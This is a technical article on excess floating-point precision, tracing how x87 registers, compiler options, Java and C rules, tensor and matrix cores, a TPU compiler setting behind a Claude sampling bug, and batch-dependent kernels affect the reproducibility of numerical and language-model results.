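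### Two meanings of "accurate"

Wilson's first piece of advice was that anyone who cared about numerical accuracy should avoid 32-bit x86 processors. Reichelt answered with the sum of 10,000 numbers, which is more accurate on exactly those processors, and suggested that the two of them were using the word differently:

- A result can be accurate because it matches what the program would give if the processor rounded to 64 bits after every operation. Only one string of bits is then correct, and a result closer to the true value counts as an error.
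- A result can be accurate because it is close to the exact mathematical answer. Many results are then acceptable, and the fewer roundings the better.

These standards lead to very different judgments of double rounding. Reichelt thought it hardly mattered, because it raises the maximum error only slightly above half a unit in the last place. Wilson saw it as a reason GCC could not get correct results from the x87 even by rounding after every operation.

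Wilson conceded that both viewpoints were valid. Reichelt agreed that it was bad for users to have no control over where rounding happened, but accepted this as a trade-off for better intermediate results. Reichelt thought rounding everywhere would make results reproducible but would also cause larger errors and slow programs down.

Reichelt's argument works for sums, but extra digits don't always make a result more accurate. The method for ln(1 + x) in Priest's example returned 0 instead of 10^−10 when a compiler kept only some copies of 1 + x at full width. A compiler that mixes widths can therefore reduce accuracy as well as consistency.

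Darcy reports that Kahan criticised the compilers for the Sun III, an older Sun computer, for using extended precision arbitrarily, and opposed a Sun proposal that would have brought the same behaviour to Java. Darcy favoured a rule from early C compilers. In `a = b*c + d`, the product and the sum have no names, so the compiler may hold them at full width, but it must round the result when assigning it to `a`. The language also needs a type for the wide format. Otherwise, a programmer who splits a long expression into two statements can't keep the extra digits, and the result can change.

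Under this rule a programmer can predict what one machine will do, but two machines can still give different results if their widest fast formats differ. Darcy argued that there are degrees of predictability, from the same compiler on the same machine to a different compiler on a different processor, and that a program can be predictable without giving the same answer everywhere.

Priest wanted programmers to choose the precision policy, because only they know what conclusions they will draw from a result. Priest listed five policies a program might need, ranging from using extended precision wherever it makes the code faster to rounding strictly to the precision and range of the 64-bit format. No language at the time supported all five.

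### Getting consistent results from the x87

Because the x87's precision setting doesn't limit the exponent range, a program that needs strict 64-bit results also has to store each result in memory and load it back. In 1998 the Java Grande Forum's *Response to "Proposal for Extension of Java Floating Point Semantics"*, from a group that promoted Java for large numerical programs, put the slowdown from storing and reloading at a factor of two to four. Results could still differ in the last bit for extremely small numbers, because the processor rounded those twice. Published methods for removing that last difference could make programs ten times slower.

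Roger Golliver of Intel found a faster method. Before a multiplication, the program scales one operand down by 2^15,360, the ratio between the largest powers of two in the two formats. A product too small for full precision in the 64-bit format is then also too small for full precision in the register, so the processor rounds it once, at the right digit. Scaling the product back up is exact, and a store to memory handles overflow. With this method, the inner loop of a matrix multiplication took about 19 clock cycles on a Pentium, compared with 8 or 9 for a version that allowed the wider exponent range.

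GCC gives programmers several partial remedies, which GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* describes:

| Option | Effect on x87 code | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `-fexcess-precision=fast` (default) | GCC may keep extra digits wherever this is faster | Rounding happens at unpredictable places |
| `-ffloat-store` | GCC keeps named variables in memory, so assignments round | Unnamed intermediate results keep their extra digits |
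| `-fexcess-precision=standard` | GCC rounds at every assignment and type conversion written in the program | Unnamed results are still wide, but by a fixed rule |
| `-mfpmath=sse` | GCC uses SSE instead of the x87 | No excess precision in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic |

GCC turns on the `standard` setting when a programmer asks for strict conformance to the C standard, for example with `-std=c99`. This setting is close to the rule Darcy favoured. It should keep results from changing with the optimisation level, but they can still differ from those of a machine that computes in 64 bits throughout. `-ffast-math` restores the `fast` setting unless the programmer specifies otherwise.

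### How SSE2 removed the cost

SSE2 added 64-bit arithmetic to SSE around 2001. Because SSE rounds each result directly to 32 or 64 bits, consistency no longer required extra stores or scaling. AMD's 64-bit extension of x86, which Intel also adopted, made SSE registers part of the standard convention for passing floating-point numbers between functions. Programs compiled for 64-bit systems therefore use SSE by default.

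Wilson had called the x87 a 1980s design that experience had shown to be a mistake, and said nobody built floating-point hardware like it any more. But Reichelt's point about sums still holds. A 64-bit total on SSE carries more rounding error than one kept in an 80-bit register, unless the program uses a better summation method.

SSE2 fixes the width of the arithmetic, but compilers can still reorder or combine operations. Arm tells developers that Arm and x86 processors give identical results for the same double-precision operations. That is sound advice about width, but two compilers may produce different operations from the same source code. Many processors have a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and rounds only once. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, 1.23 × 1.23 is 1.5129, which rounds to 1.51. Subtracting the product from itself gives 0 if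 the processor rounds both copies. A fused instruction gives 0.0029 if it keeps the first copy exact and −0.0029 if it keeps the second exact. The Java Grande Forum warned that careless use of the instruction could wrongly make the number under the square root in the quadratic formula negative.

### Java's change of rule and its return

Sun, Java's developer, promised programmers that a Java program would run the same way anywhere, and the first version of Java required strict 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which was slow on the x87. In 1998 Sun proposed letting Java systems use the full precision and range of the registers. The Java Grande Forum objected that the proposal hardly limited when a system could do so. The Forum's example sets `a` to 1/3, copies `a` into an array, and compares `a` with the copy. Under Sun's proposal, the comparison could come out either true or false.

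The Forum proposed allowing only the wider exponent range by default, which affects results only when a calculation overflows or underflows. Programmers would use a keyword, `strictfp`, to request exact arithmetic. Java 1.2 adopted the keyword and a roughly similar default rule.

Almost two decades later, Darcy (2017) argued in *JEP 306*, a proposal to change Java, that SSE2 had removed the reason for the looser default. The change carried little risk because Java had always allowed systems to compute strictly and programs could not require looser arithmetic, so robust code already had to work under strict rules. Java 17 made all floating-point arithmetic strict again, and `strictfp` no longer has any effect.

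### FLT_EVAL_METHOD, which only reports

C took another approach. Its 1999 standard lets a compiler evaluate expressions in a wider format than their type, but provides a constant, `FLT_EVAL_METHOD`, that a program can read to find out which format the compiler uses. Priest gives the meanings of its values:

| Value | Format in which the compiler evaluates expressions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Each expression in the format of its own type |
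| 1 | 32-bit expressions in the 64-bit format |
| 2 | 32-bit and 64-bit expressions in the format of `long double` |
| −1 | Indeterminable |

SSE2, `strictfp` and GCC's options all change the arithmetic, or at least where rounding happens, but `FLT_EVAL_METHOD` changes neither. A platform where its value is 2 keeps its extra digits, and the programmer can allow for them.

Priest shows how a program can adapt to the precision the compiler uses. The example splits a 64-bit number into two halves by multiplying it by 2^k + 1, where the right k depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The program reads `FLT_EVAL_METHOD` and chooses k = 38 if the compiler works in 64 significand bits, and k = 27 if it works in 53. If `FLT_EVAL_METHOD` is −1, the program does not compile.

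The constant describes only the width, not the order of operations or whether the compiler used fused multiply-adds. Priest also complained that programmers might have to write a separate version of a program for each of its values.

### Where the 80-bit format survives

The format remains in use mainly through C's `long double` type, whose width depends on the platform:

| Platform | `long double` | Significand precision (bits) |
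|---|---|---|
| Linux on x86 | x87 80-bit format | 64 |
| Windows, Microsoft's compiler | Same as the 64-bit type | 53 |
| macOS on Apple's ARM chips | Same as the 64-bit type | 53 |
| Linux on 64-bit ARM | 128-bit format, usually in software | 113 |

Microsoft may have dropped the 80-bit type for consistency. Darcy's understanding in 1998 was that the company wanted Windows NT to behave more similarly on x86 and on Alpha, a processor with only the 32-bit and 64-bit formats.

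These differences affect users who never write C. R, a programming language for statistics, adds numbers in `long double` on platforms where that type is wider than 64 bits, then converts the total to 64 bits. If R adds 1, 2^−53 and 2^−53 on x86 Linux, the register holds 1 + 2^−52 exactly, and R returns that value. On an Apple ARM chip, the tie rule rounds each sum back to 1, so R returns 1. NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, adds 64-bit numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, so the 80-bit format doesn't affect its ordinary sums. However, its `longdouble` type varies by platform.

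### Excess precision returns with 16-bit numbers

Most x86 processors have no instructions for general arithmetic on FP16 numbers. They convert the numbers to FP32, compute, and convert back. According to GCC's *Half-Precision Floating Point* (2025), the compiler by default keeps intermediate FP16 results in 32-bit precision on processors without AVX512-FP16, an Intel extension with true 16-bit arithmetic. With the extension, it rounds to 16 bits after each operation. The two methods can give inconsistent results, according to the same documentation.

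The FP16 sum 2,048 + 1 + 1 can come out as 2,048 or 2,050, depending on the width of the intermediates. FP16 numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so 2,049 lies halfway between two of them, and true 16-bit arithmetic rounds it back to 2,048 after each addition. With FP32 intermediates, the total reaches 2,050, which FP16 can store. The difference can be much larger. For x = 60,000, `(x + x) - x` overflows to infinity in true FP16 arithmetic but gives 60,000 with FP32 intermediates. The x87 avoided overflow in `v*v/v` in much the same way.

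Clang, another widely used C compiler, planned the same default. McCall (2022), a Clang developer, wrote in a GCC bug report that Clang would follow the C standard's rules for excess precision and that its team also wanted to let users turn this behavior off.

GCC's option `-fexcess-precision=16` rounds to 16 bits after each operation, for both FP16 and BF16, and the compiler for Google's AI chips has a related flag. Rounding back works well because FP32 has the 24 bits of precision that FP16 needs to make double rounding harmless. For basic operations, a processor without 16-bit arithmetic can therefore reproduce the results of one that has it, but it has to do extra conversions.

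Hardware designers use the same approach to test number formats before building a chip. Saiki and colleagues wrote MPFX, a library that computes in FP64 or another sufficiently precise form and then rounds each result to the small format under study. Its operations ran on average 6.4 times as fast as those of MPFR, an established library for arbitrary-precision arithmetic, and still gave correctly rounded results.

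## Wider internal arithmetic in the chips that run AI models

Rounding back to 16 bits can reproduce FP16 results because the IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each single operation, but AI chips combine several operations when they multiply matrices. NVIDIA's tensor cores, introduced with its V100 processor in 2017, and AMD's matrix cores multiply several pairs of low-precision numbers, add the products in a wider internal format, and return one number. Neither company publishes the exact rounding rules for its circuits, so researchers have had to work them out by experiment.

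### How a tensor core forms a dot product

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, a sum of products of pairs of numbers. A tensor core computes it in blocks:

d = c + a1·b1 + a2·b2 + … + an·bn

Here c is the running total, usually in FP32, and d is the new total. On NVIDIA's A100, n is 8 for 16-bit inputs, so computing a TinyLlama logit, a sum of 2,048 products, takes 256 blocks.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, describe what happens inside a block. For FP16 or BF16 inputs and an FP32 total, and leaving infinities and invalid values aside, the steps are:

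1. The circuit multiplies each pair exactly. Two 11-bit significands give a product of at most 22 bits, and it keeps them all.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c, and shifts the other significands to the right until they line up with it.
3. It keeps a fixed number of binary places and drops any bits that the shift has pushed past the end.
4. It adds the aligned numbers exactly, as if they were integers, so their order within the block makes no difference.
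5. It converts the sum to FP32 and drops whatever doesn't fit into 24 significand bits.

Ordinary FP32 code would round after each of the eight additions. A tensor core loses digits only in steps 3 and 5, but it loses them by cutting them off. In a long sum of positive numbers, the errors therefore all point downwards, whereas errors from rounding to nearest tend to cancel. (If the program asks for an FP16 total, the circuit does round to nearest in step 5.)

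*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) gives the number of binary places in step 3 as 23 for the V100, 24 for the A100, and 25 for the H100 and B200. Counting the digit before the point, the accumulators are 24, 25 and 26 bits wide. The number of products per block has also grown, from 4 on the V100 to 8 on the A100 and 16 on the H100 and B200.

An x87 register has 40 more significand bits than an FP32 number. A tensor core's accumulator is much wider than its 16-bit inputs, but at most two bits wider than the FP32 total it returns.

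### Finding the rules from outside

NVIDIA's documentation guarantees that the circuits accumulate in at least single precision, but states that "accumulation order, rounding and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified". (Subnormal numbers are the nonzero numbers closest to zero in a format.) The IEEE 754 standard also prescribes no order for the additions in a dot product, and it allows a wider internal format without specifying when or how to round (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021, *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*).

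Fasi and colleagues compare this to the years before the standard, when every computer had its own arithmetic and a program called Paranoia ran calculations whose results revealed how that arithmetic worked. They tested tensor cores the same way, using inputs, called test vectors, whose exact sum is known and whose computed sum depends on one design choice.

*Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) gives formulas that produce test vectors for any combination of formats. One test, which counts the extra binary places, sets c to 1 and two of the products to 2^−24. The exact total is 1 + 2^−23, the first FP32 number above 1.

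The V100's circuit lines both products up with the 1, which puts their only nonzero digit in the 24th binary place. It keeps 23 places, so it drops both products and returns 1. The A100 keeps 24 places, so it includes both products, which add up to 2^−23, and its result is exact.

The A100 and H100 give different results for a second sum. The products are now 2^−24, 2^−25 and 2^−25, and the exact total is again 1 + 2^−23. The A100 drops the two smaller products, which leaves 1 + 2^−24, and converting that to FP32 gives 1. The H100 keeps a 25th binary place and gets the exact total.

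| Processor | 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−24 | 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−25 + 2^−25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 unit, adding from left to right | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1 + 2^−23 | 1 |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 1 + 2^−23 | 1 + 2^−23 |
| AMD MI100, MI250 and MI300X | 1 + 2^−23 | 1 + 2^−23 |

Fasi and colleagues also found that raising one input of a tensor core can lower the result. This can happen under the V100's rules. Suppose c is 2 − 2^−23, the last FP32 number before 2, and four products are each 2^−23. All five numbers fit within the 23 places, so the sum is exactly 2 + 3 × 2^−23, which the final truncation reduces to 2 + 2^−22. If c is raised to 2, its exponent is one higher, so the 23 places reach down only to 2^−22. All four products are then dropped, and the result is 2.

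### What random inputs turned up

A test vector can reveal only features that somebody thought to test. For their NVIDIA study, Khattak and Mikaitis therefore used test vectors only as a first step. They wrote a software simulator of each tensor core from the results, ran the simulator and the real chip on sets of ten million random inputs, and investigated every case where the two disagreed. They then corrected the simulator and repeated the comparison. They covered eleven processors this way, from the V100 to the B200.

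The first round of disagreements came from step 2. The circuit takes a product's exponent to be the sum of the two input exponents, even if the product's significand is 2 or more. On the V100, let c be 0 and let the products be 2.25, 2^−23 and 2^−23:

- If the program forms 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, both inputs have exponent 0. The product keeps exponent 0, the small products survive, and the result is 2.25 + 2^−22.
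- If the program forms it as 1 × 2.25, the second input is stored as 1.125 × 2^1. The product has exponent 1, the small products fall off the end, and the result is 2.25.

The same three products give two different totals, depending on how the first one came about. Earlier studies had missed this. To measure the effect, Khattak and Mikaitis simulated the earlier descriptions of the hardware and compared the results with the chips' output on 100,000 random FP16 inputs between −128 and 128. Results from a description that Hickmann and Bradford published in 2019 differed from the V100's on 55.4% of the inputs. Results from the description that Khattak and Mikaitis had built from test vectors alone were wrong on 22.5% of the inputs for the V100, 15.5% for the A100 and 13% for the H100. The corrected simulators matched the chips on every input.

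These rates count results that differ in any bit, however small the difference. Still, the description from test vectors had the right block size and number of binary places for the V100, and one missing detail changed more than a fifth of the results. Two chips that differ in several details probably disagree often.

Random testing can miss mismatches because nobody can try all the inputs. A block of 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10^77 possible inputs. After Khattak and Mikaitis posted their simulators on GitHub, a user there found further mismatches for extremely small BF16 numbers, which led to another correction.

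In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, a later study of AMD's chips, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) calculated that ten million random inputs without a mismatch give 99.9999% confidence that the chance of a mismatch on another input drawn the same way is below about 1.4 in a million. One of the faults in their simulator had shown up only once in 1.25 million inputs.

### Where the logical analysis disagrees

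In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey (2025) studied NVIDIA's first three generations of tensor cores, Volta, Turing and Ampere (the V100, T4 and A100), using an SMT solver. This is a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, or proves that there are none. Valpey wrote the possible designs of a tensor core as logical formulas, so that the solver could look for inputs for which two designs would give different results. Valpey's findings disagreed with the earlier probing on three points.

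The first is the rounding rule. Tensor cores cut off digits of the separate terms, which matches none of the standard's rounding modes. Fasi and colleagues had concluded that tensor cores round towards zero, which fits their tests with positive numbers. Valpey subtracted a tiny number, about 2^−40, from 2. The exact result lies just below 2, so rounding towards zero would give the previous FP32 number, 2 − 2^−23. The tensor core returns 2 because the tiny number is lost during alignment, before the subtraction.

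The second concerns the top end of the accumulator, which needs spare bits, called carry bits, so that a growing sum doesn't overflow. Fasi and colleagues had found at least two carry bits, and Valpey found three. Khattak and Mikaitis also detected three on two consumer graphics cards, one from the A100's generation and one from the next. In their later study, they argue that the A100 must have a fourth, since a sum of nine terms can need it, but they know of no test that would show it directly.

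The third is the conversion to FP16 when a program asks for an FP16 total. Earlier work attributed this rounding to software, but Valpey places it in the hardware. If software did the rounding, a new version of a library could change the results on the same chip.

None of the three affects the sums in the table above, but simulating a tensor core exactly requires getting the first one right. Later studies by Xie and colleagues and by Khattak and Mikaitis support Valpey on it, since both find that the circuits cut off the shifted bits. The solver needed six hours to find a test vector for the A100's carry bits and still didn't reach a final answer. It also compares only the designs that someone has written down, and the formulas did not include the quirk with 1.5 × 1.5.

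### AMD's three designs

AMD changed its method with each of the three generations that Khattak and colleagues tested, which it calls CDNA 1, 2 and 3.

The MI100, from the first generation, adds each block exactly and then rounds once, to nearest. Khattak and colleagues showed this by adding 1, 2^−24 and a third, much smaller number. The first two sum to a tie, which rounds to 1, so adding the third should make the result round up. The chip rounded up every time, even when the third number was as small as the format allows, so it was losing no digits. Earlier probing had found only three extra bits in this chip.

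The second generation (MI210 and MI250) adds the products in pairs and rounds to FP32 after each addition, computing c + ((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)), where p1 to p4 are the products. The result can therefore depend on the order of the inputs. If c is 1 and two products are 2^−24, the total is 1 + 2^−23. If p1 is 1 and p2 and p3 are 2^−24, each small product is added to the 1 separately and lost to rounding, so the total is 1. This generation also replaces subnormal numbers with zero.

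The third generation (MI300A and MI300X) goes back to adding a whole block at once, but brings in the running total only after the products. When it aligns that total, it rounds down, towards minus infinity. Xie and colleagues give the example 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001. The two products cancel, so the answer should be −0.000001. But 2048 × 2048 is 2^22, and with 24 binary places the smallest step at that size is 0.25. The circuit therefore rounds −0.000001 down and returns −0.25, whereas NVIDIA's chips return 0.

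An error like this occurs only with large products that cancel and a small negative running total, but the bias is more general. When Xie and colleagues simulated the unit on random matrices with large entries, the errors tended to be negative. With rounding towards zero, the errors spread evenly around zero. AMD seems to have noticed the problem, since the same chip's instructions for 8-bit inputs include an extra check that prevents it.

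For FP16 inputs and an FP32 total, the designs compare as follows:

| Processor | Products per block | Binary places kept in alignment | Running total joins | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | With the products | Cut off |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | With the products | Cut off |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | With the products | Cut off |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | With the products | To nearest |
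| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4, added in pairs | FP32 rounding after each addition | After the products | To nearest |
| AMD MI300A, MI300X | 8 | 24 | After the products | To nearest |

### Two answers from one chip

A tensor core produces the same bits whenever it runs the same instruction on the same inputs. Otherwise, the simulators could not have matched millions of results. However, one chip can offer several instructions for the same calculation.

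Wider internal arithmetic matters most for the 8-bit FP8 formats, which have only 3 or 4 significand bits. On the H100, programs can multiply FP8 matrices in two ways. The `wgmma` instructions use the chip's native FP8 circuits, which keep 13 binary places. The `mma.sync` instructions first convert the numbers to FP16 and use the FP16 circuits, which keep 25. By these rules, 1 + 2^−14 + 2^−14 gives 1 with `wgmma` and 1 + 2^−13 with `mma.sync`, although the inputs are identical and both totals are FP32.

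Xie and colleagues report that the narrow FP8 accumulator had already caused trouble in training language models. They recommend using the slower FP16 or BF16 instructions for FP8 data on these chips. NVIDIA widened the native FP8 circuits to 25 places in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. A model in FP8 can therefore give different numbers on an H100 and a B200, or on the same H100 with different versions of a library.

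### What software can do about it

Khattak and colleagues conclude that matching results across different devices' matrix circuits "cannot be achieved by software control". The alignment and the cutting happen inside a single instruction. A program can choose the instruction and its inputs, but it cannot set the number of binary places or the rounding, and it cannot read the intermediate sum. On the x87, a program could at least force a rounding by storing each result in memory.

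That conclusion is about the low-precision formats. For FP64 inputs, Xie and colleagues describe NVIDIA's and AMD's matrix circuits with the same algorithm, a chain of standard fused multiply-adds, each rounded as IEEE 754 requires. The two companies' chips can therefore produce the same bits when they follow the standard. They don't follow it for 16-bit inputs, and Khattak and Mikaitis suggest this is because rounding after every step needs extra circuitry and AI workloads tend to tolerate the errors.

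Developers can also avoid the matrix circuits and use a processor's ordinary FP32 units, which follow the standard much more closely, but they lose the speed they bought the chip for. Another option is to simulate one chip on another. Both research groups have written software that does this and reproduces the hardware's results bit for bit. It is far too slow to run a language model, but it can show whether a difference between two machines comes from the chips.

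How much the differences matter depends on the calculation. Khattak and colleagues used their simulators in a signal-processing algorithm that repeats matrix products many times. The results for AMD's chips and NVIDIA's B200 looked the same on a graph but were not identical, and the researchers could not trace the variation in the differences to any single feature. In another experiment, which builds high-precision products out of low-precision ones, the B200 had a larger error than AMD's chips with 16-bit inputs, and the gap grew with matrix size. The researchers attribute this to the B200 cutting digits off.

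### A compiler that widened some of the steps

In one case on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, the extra width came from a compiler. Anthropic runs its Claude models on TPUs as well as on NVIDIA and Amazon chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes three faults that had worsened some of Claude's answers in August and early September. Two of them, a routing error and a wrong setting on TPU servers, were unrelated to excess precision. The third came to light because of a precision problem that Anthropic had first met in December 2024.

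Engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs would sometimes drop the most probable token at temperature zero (greedy decoding). They added a workaround and only later found the cause. Claude's software computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the part of a TPU that does this kind of work natively computes in FP32. XLA, the compiler for TPUs, can run some steps in FP32 to save time, and the setting that allows this, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, is on by default. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

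Rounding can cause a token to be lost. Suppose the two most likely tokens have logits of 20.05 and 20.06, which both become 20.0 in BF16. (Claude's software was comparing probabilities, but the rounding is easier to see with logits.)

1. One step finds the maximum in FP32, which is 20.06.
2. The next step keeps every token whose BF16 logit is at least as large as the maximum.
3. Since 20.0 is less than 20.06, it keeps neither of the two.

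If both steps had used BF16, the maximum would have been 20.0 and both tokens would have passed. If both had used FP32, only the second token would have passed, which is correct. The wider format causes a problem here only because one step uses it and the other doesn't. Priest's test of whether a stored quotient equals 3.0/7.0 fails on the x87 for the same reason.

In August 2025 the engineers reproduced the mismatch in a few lines of code. They concluded that XLA had behaved as designed, since the setting allows such a mismatch. Late that month they released a rewrite of the code that chooses tokens, which dealt with the precision problem directly, and removed the December workaround.

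Removing the workaround exposed a separate bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate "top-k" operation, which returns the k largest values in a list and accepts small mistakes among the lowest of them. On TPUs, its results were occasionally far off, but only for certain combinations of model setup and batch size. Anthropic describes this as a compiler bug, so rounding doesn't explain it, although a rounding problem led the engineers to it.

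The bug was hard to catch for reasons familiar to x87 programmers. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4, although it had not been able to reproduce the bug there.

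Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become much more efficient, and moved some more steps to FP32, at a slight loss of efficiency. Once every step that compares two values uses the same format, the compiler can no longer create a mismatch between them.

Anthropic's usual evaluations, which include benchmarks, had not detected the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to the company, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model can therefore occasionally drop its most probable token without a visible change in its score.

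### The x87, tensor cores and the compiler setting compared

The TPU case is closer to the x87 than the tensor cores are. On both the TPU and the x87, a compiler decides which results keep their extra digits, and programmers can overrule it. The x87 compiler may do this by spilling some results to memory, for instance. In a tensor core, the extra digits are part of the circuit and are gone by the time the program receives a result.

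| | x87 | Tensor and matrix cores | `xla_allow_excess_precision` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wider | Registers with 64 significand bits, for programs that declare 24 or 53 | The sum inside a block, with 24 to 26 bits on NVIDIA's chips for inputs of 8 or 11 | Some steps of a BF16 program, which run in FP32 with 24 bits instead of 8 |
| Who decides | The compiler, along with the operating system or library that sets the x87's precision | The chip's designers, although software picks the instruction | The compiler, step by step |
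| Does it vary on one machine? | Yes, with the compiler, its options and small changes to the code | Not for the same instruction and inputs, but two instructions for the same calculation can differ | Yes, between steps of the same program |
| Can it be switched off? | Yes, by using SSE; the x87's own precision setting leaves the wider exponent range | No, a program can only avoid these circuits | Yes, with the setting itself, or by using FP32 for all the steps concerned |

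## From a different last bit to a different answer

A tensor core repeats its results exactly, but someone who sends the same question to a language model twice can get two different answers, even with greedy decoding. This can happen because a system can be reproducible in one sense and not in another.

### Run-to-run determinism, batch invariance and other machines

A program is run-to-run deterministic if it gives identical bits every time it runs with the same complete input on the same machine. Thinking Machines tested this on a GPU (a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models). A short program multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of random BF16 numbers, repeated the multiplication 1,000 times and found that every entry matched the first result each time.

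Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the machine processes with it. Inference engines, the programs that run trained models, group requests into batches because GPUs are most efficient on large matrices, and each request supplies some of the rows. Another test in the same post multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix and keeps the first row of the result, then multiplies the first row on its own. The two results are mathematically equal, but on the GPU they differed by up to 1,669.25. Running the script again gives the same difference, so this product is deterministic from run to run but not batch-invariant.

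The gap is that large because the test uses evenly spaced numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. The products reach a million each and mostly cancel. Adding them from left to right takes the total to about a billion, where FP32 numbers are 64 apart, and then back down to at most 1.7 million. Cancellation on this scale is rare in language models, where a change of batch size usually affects only the last few digits.

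Thinking Machines notes that a script should print the same number each time on one setup, but may print a different number on another GPU or another version of PyTorch, the library it uses. For example, the V100 and A100 GPUs return different totals for 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−24.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, define batch invariance formally. Let F be a kernel, a program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and let F_n(X)_i be its output for request i in a batch X of n requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if

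x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j for all n, m, i and j.

This property means that a request gets the same output in any batch and at any position in it. Most standard kernels have only a weaker property, position invariance, where a request can move to another row without changing its result as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues built a serving system with a proof that a request's answer doesn't depend on the requests around it. The guarantee covers only one type of hardware, one set of kernels, one number format and one number of GPUs.

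### How other people's requests change an answer

Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines post in September 2025, explains the varying answers in five steps:

1. A kernel that adds the same numbers in another order can return different last bits.
2. For a given input, each kernel in a language model's forward pass (the computation that turns text into logits) always adds in the same order. The forward pass therefore repeats exactly.
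3. The order changes with the batch size, because kernels divide the work among the GPU's cores in whatever way keeps the cores busy.
4. The batch size depends on how many requests the server has at that moment, which depends on other users.
5. A user can neither see nor control that traffic. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would give the same answers, but to each user the answers seem to vary at random.

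Zhao and colleagues illustrate the third step with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch contains only this row, the kernel splits it between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. On the three-digit decimal machine from earlier, the row 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 adds up to 101 alone and to 100 in a batch of four.

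Batch size can also change which instructions a library uses. A tensor-core instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so libraries switch to one built for fewer rows, which may add numbers in a different order internally. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually avoid the tensor cores.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

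Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones and repeated the test, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the strongest evidence for the argument because only the kernels changed, with the same model, prompt and parallel hardware in both tests.

### The explanation it rejects

Many people had blamed the randomness on thread timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each adds its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions is different every time. The post quotes Yuan and colleagues, for example, who write that parallel operations across threads can give different results depending on execution order.

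Such kernels exist. They use an atomic add, an instruction that guarantees every number is added to the total but doesn't guarantee the order. Kernels for language models usually don't need it. If there are enough rows, each core can sum a whole row. Otherwise, the kernel can split up each sum. For example, it can divide 100 numbers into five groups of 20, give each group to a core, and add the five subtotals in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines, a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. They remain in a few other places, such as some attention code used in training.

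The matrix product that matched 1,000 times is evidence against thread timing as the cause of differing results, because it ran on the same parallel hardware. It doesn't undermine Yuan and colleagues' measurements. They compared runs with different batch sizes, GPU types and numbers of GPUs, all of which can change the arithmetic in a repeatable way.

An inference engine's scheduling can still make results vary from run to run. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that the vLLM engine splits long prompts when memory is short, at points users can't control. With large models or batches, their results then varied between runs. Even on one GPU, batch-invariant kernels didn't fully prevent results from changing with batch size.

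### Fixing the order, and what it costs

The fix is to make each kernel add numbers in the same order at every batch size. In normalization, which rescales the numbers belonging to one token, each core handles whole rows, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix products, the engine uses one kernel configuration for all shapes, which Thinking Machines found to be about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

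Attention, the operation in which each token draws on the tokens before it, is harder to make batch-invariant. It sums over all the earlier tokens, and engines usually split that sum into however many parts keep the GPU busy. For example, an engine might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead of their number, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232. The split then stays the same whether the engine processes the text all at once or one token at a time.

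Thinking Machines timed deterministic inference on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a later one with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62% longer than standard vLLM.

SGLang, another inference engine, soon added a deterministic mode based on the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes tests of 50 trials each that mixed prompts of different lengths in batches of different sizes. One prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced a single output in deterministic mode. With the two faster attention kernels, deterministic mode took 24 to 46% longer than normal mode, 34% on average.

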